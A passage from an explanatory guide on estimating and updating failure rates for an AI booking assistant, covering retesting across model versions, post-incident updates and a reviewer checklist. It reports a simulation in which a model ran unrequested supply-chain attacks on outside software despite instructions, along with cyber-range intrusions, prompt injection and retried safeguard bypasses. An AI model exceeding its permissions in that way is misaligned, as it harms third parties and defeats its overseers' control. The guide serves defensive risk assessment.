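A new model can multiply the rate of a failure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in simulations AISI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same change of model may reduce other failures. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to make unauthorized transactions or destroy data. The travel company therefore has to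 test each important failure again, because it can't update its list by multiplying every rate by the same factor.

The company can rerun its old test emails and attacks on every new version. It also needs new ones, since developers may have fixed exactly the weaknesses that the old attacks exploited. OpenAI did both with Astra. It retried the ways around Astra's safeguards that earlier testing had found, and it ran new rounds of automated attacks.

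An assistant that stores and reuses lessons from past emails can also change without anyone installing anything, so it may behave differently in June than it did in January. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change a system keeps as a new version, with its own tests and a comparison of failure rates before and after. For the travel company, it may be simpler to have someone approve lessons before the assistant stores them.

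Attackers can improve while the assistant stays the same. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The models ran with their safeguards off and no security staff to respond. After the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also expects freely downloadable models to reach similar cyber capabilities during 2027.

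That test involved breaking into networks, so it provides little evidence of how often a planted instruction would fool a booking assistant. It is still a good reason to treat the attack estimates as temporary. The travel company could review them every six months, and sooner after any change to the model, tools, permissions or volume of mail.

### Updating the estimates after an incident

The company can soon tell whether its estimate of a frequent failure was wrong. At 100 wrong booking changes a year, it should see about 25 in a quarter. If that estimate is right and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing 40 or more is less than 1%. At 40 a quarter, the privilege-separated design would make 160 wrong changes a year, above the tie point of 140. Before the engineers conclude that the design is worse than they thought, they should check whether one bad data feed caused most of the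 40.

Suppose the company makes a repair, and the next 20,000 emails produce 15 wrong changes, so the rate falls from 1.6 to 0.75 per 1,000 emails. The repair probably helped, but it may not account for the whole drop, because companies tend to make repairs after an unusually bad quarter, and the next quarter would often be better anyway. Pan and colleagues want each failure logged with the system's version, the amount of use, the failure's severity and the corrective action, so that the company can make this comparison.

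Disclosures are too rare to count this way, so the engineers combine the original estimate with new experience, as they would with an expert's judgement. If they give their estimate of 0.005 a year the same weight as 100 years of experience, it counts as half a disclosure in 100 years. A year without a disclosure lowers the rate only to 0.5 / 101, or 0.00495. One disclosure in the first year raises it to 1.5 / 101, or 0.0149, which removes almost all of the $20,000 advantage over the safeguarded single agent.

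Counting the original estimate as 100 years of evidence gives it a lot of weight for a design that exists mostly as a diagram. If it counts as only ten years, one disclosure raises the estimated rate to 0.095 and the design's total cost to about $281,000 a year. The company should choose the weight before anything goes wrong, because afterwards the people who chose the design will have a reason to prefer 100 years, which keeps the estimated rate lower.

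The engineers also have to find out how the disclosure happened. If it came through a path missing from their drawing, they can close that path, but they shouldn't simply restore the old estimate, because they may have missed other paths too.

Even a good record of incidents covers only what has already happened. Help Net Security quotes AISI's warning that a full assessment requires finding kinds of failure that earlier models never showed, which is an unsolved technical problem.

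### A checklist for the reviewer

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. It sets out the system's intended function, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, how the developers measured and tested the system, how they will monitor it, and the limits of the evidence. A reviewer comparing several designs can start with the same points and add questions about how to choose between them.

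1. What should the assistant do, and which requests may it pass to staff?
2. Did every design have the same model, tasks, overall permissions, attackers and budget? If not, why not?
3. Does every failure have an entry for every design, even if the entry is "cannot happen" or "not examined"?
4. Does any incident appear on the list twice, for example once as a cause and once as an effect?
5. Do the severity ratings cover the final harm, including what customers lose?
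6. Does every failure rate come with an amount of use, a date and a model version?
7. Where a test found no failures, did the analyst calculate an upper bound instead of assuming zero?
8. Do the attack estimates include how often people will try, and did testers adapt their attacks to each design?
9. Which failures or safeguards could fail together?
10. Does the comparison give totals both with and without safeguards, including what the safeguards cost and any failures they add?
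11. If a safeguard depends on human approval, has the company tested whether people notice bad requests?
12. Did the managers set a limit on very large losses before they saw the results, and does the chosen design meet it comfortably?
13. How far would each important estimate have to move to change the choice, and did the analyst choose the safeguards again when testing this?
14. What is the most useful thing to measure next, and would it cost less than it could save?
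15. Which changes would make the estimates invalid, and when do they expire if nothing changes?
16. Who receives incident reports, and does that person have the authority to reopen the decision?
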